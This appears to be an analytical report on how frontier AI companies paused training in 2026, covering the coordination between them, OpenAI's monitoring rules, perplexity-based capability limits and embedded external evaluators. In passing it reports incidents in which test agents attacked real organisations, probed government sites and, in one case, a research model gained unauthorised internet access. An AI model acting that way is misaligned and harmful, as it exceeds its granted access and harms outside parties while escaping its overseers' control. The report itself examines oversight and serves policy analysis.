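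| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July, one of them during the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model that gained unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no new incident |

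In August, OpenAI at first seemed to be stopping alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, and Axios reported Anthropic's argument that existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too, though the two statements may refer to different kinds of work. OpenAI could not have relied on Anthropic's pause until Anthropic disclosed it. A promise to stop if the other side stops is therefore of little use unless the other side's pause is visible.

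The two August pauses also had similar causes. Both companies had just discovered that their agents had attacked real organisations during tests, and each might have paused regardless of the other. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the mood to a yellow flag in a motor race, when every driver has to slow down, but notes that the companies had no formal agreement. Nolan mentions another possible common cause, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses.

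A better test of whether companies follow each other is a case in which only one of them has had an incident, and September comes close. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, and there is no public sign that a rival joined it. Anthropic's next announced delay began in November, and Lotz reports that Dario Amodei said the decision was proactive. This pattern suggests that the companies mainly reacted to their own incidents and standards, but the evidence is only one or two events.

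Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence that a company will hold back without a promise from its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research aimed at improving later ones. A firm in the halt game would not stop alone, so Anthropic either expected to gain something from stopping first or thought continuing was bad for it whatever others did.

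The stated reasons for a pause may be incomplete. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free some of that power. According to Nolan, both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, which gave them a reason to reassure investors. But OpenAI's response seems to be more than a gesture, since its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company has said it won't pass that cost on to customers.

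None of these interruptions took a model off the market. The technology site tbreak reported that the August pause partly followed preliminary evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Later tests or stronger safeguards may have settled the concern, but the most alarming reading of the evidence led to tighter internal security without a long delay for customers.

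The new security rules require OpenAI to act on unresolved warnings. According to Fortune (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run or test if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other tasks remained on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. Stopping one run for a few hours gives up far less than withholding a product, which may be why OpenAI could accept a worst-case rule here.

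### Agreeing on a limit

The companies have also tried to coordinate openly. Siddiqui reports that in September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement looked difficult. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that used a measure called perplexity.

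Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over a long text, where p is that probability, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing evenly among 7.4 possibilities. A lower perplexity generally means a more capable model.

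Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan under which laboratories would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would rise over time, and the education technologist Stephen Downes, commenting on the OpenAI essay, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since the plan can still cause long delays if the conditions for passing each limit are demanding.

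Four days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its loss figures and published Anthropic's own "in kind". This is the clearest recorded case of one company responding to the other, though Anthropic reciprocated with information rather than restraint.

Kaplan also argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is measured after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve scientific problems or write code, so two models with the same loss may have very different abilities. Companies could also manipulate the figure. A limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning instead, and Nolan reports that both companies had identified their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the summer's incidents.

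Under Pachocki's plan, a company may pass a capability limit once its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a certain milestone. Perplexity might show precisely where the limit is, but even an ideal measure of capability would not show whether a company has reached the milestone. Deciding that would still require safety evaluations, whose quality is disputed. If two companies read the same evaluations differently, one could pass the limit in good faith while the other thought the first had broken the agreement.

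OpenAI intends to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories whether or not governments support them, and is also asking Congress for mandatory rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, wants pacing to be "predictable, verifiable" rather than a series of ad hoc decisions. That requires someone outside the companies who can check what they do.

### Assessors inside the companies

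Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, specified that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would work with access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

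OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if rivals and customers saw a report only after a model was already in use.

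METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of this kind of access, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know roughly what was withheld.

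Such reports can make it much harder for a company to invent a result, though the result may still be unclear. Full access removed much of the doubt about honesty, but METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3, and disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a related threshold.

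The redactions also most affect the developers who would most need the evidence to coordinate. Anthropic said they were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint is one of those developers, so it has to rely on METR's summary. METR's work with both companies may help, because each can expect METR to apply similar standards to the other. But if METR misreads a new kind of evidence, both companies may act on the same mistake.
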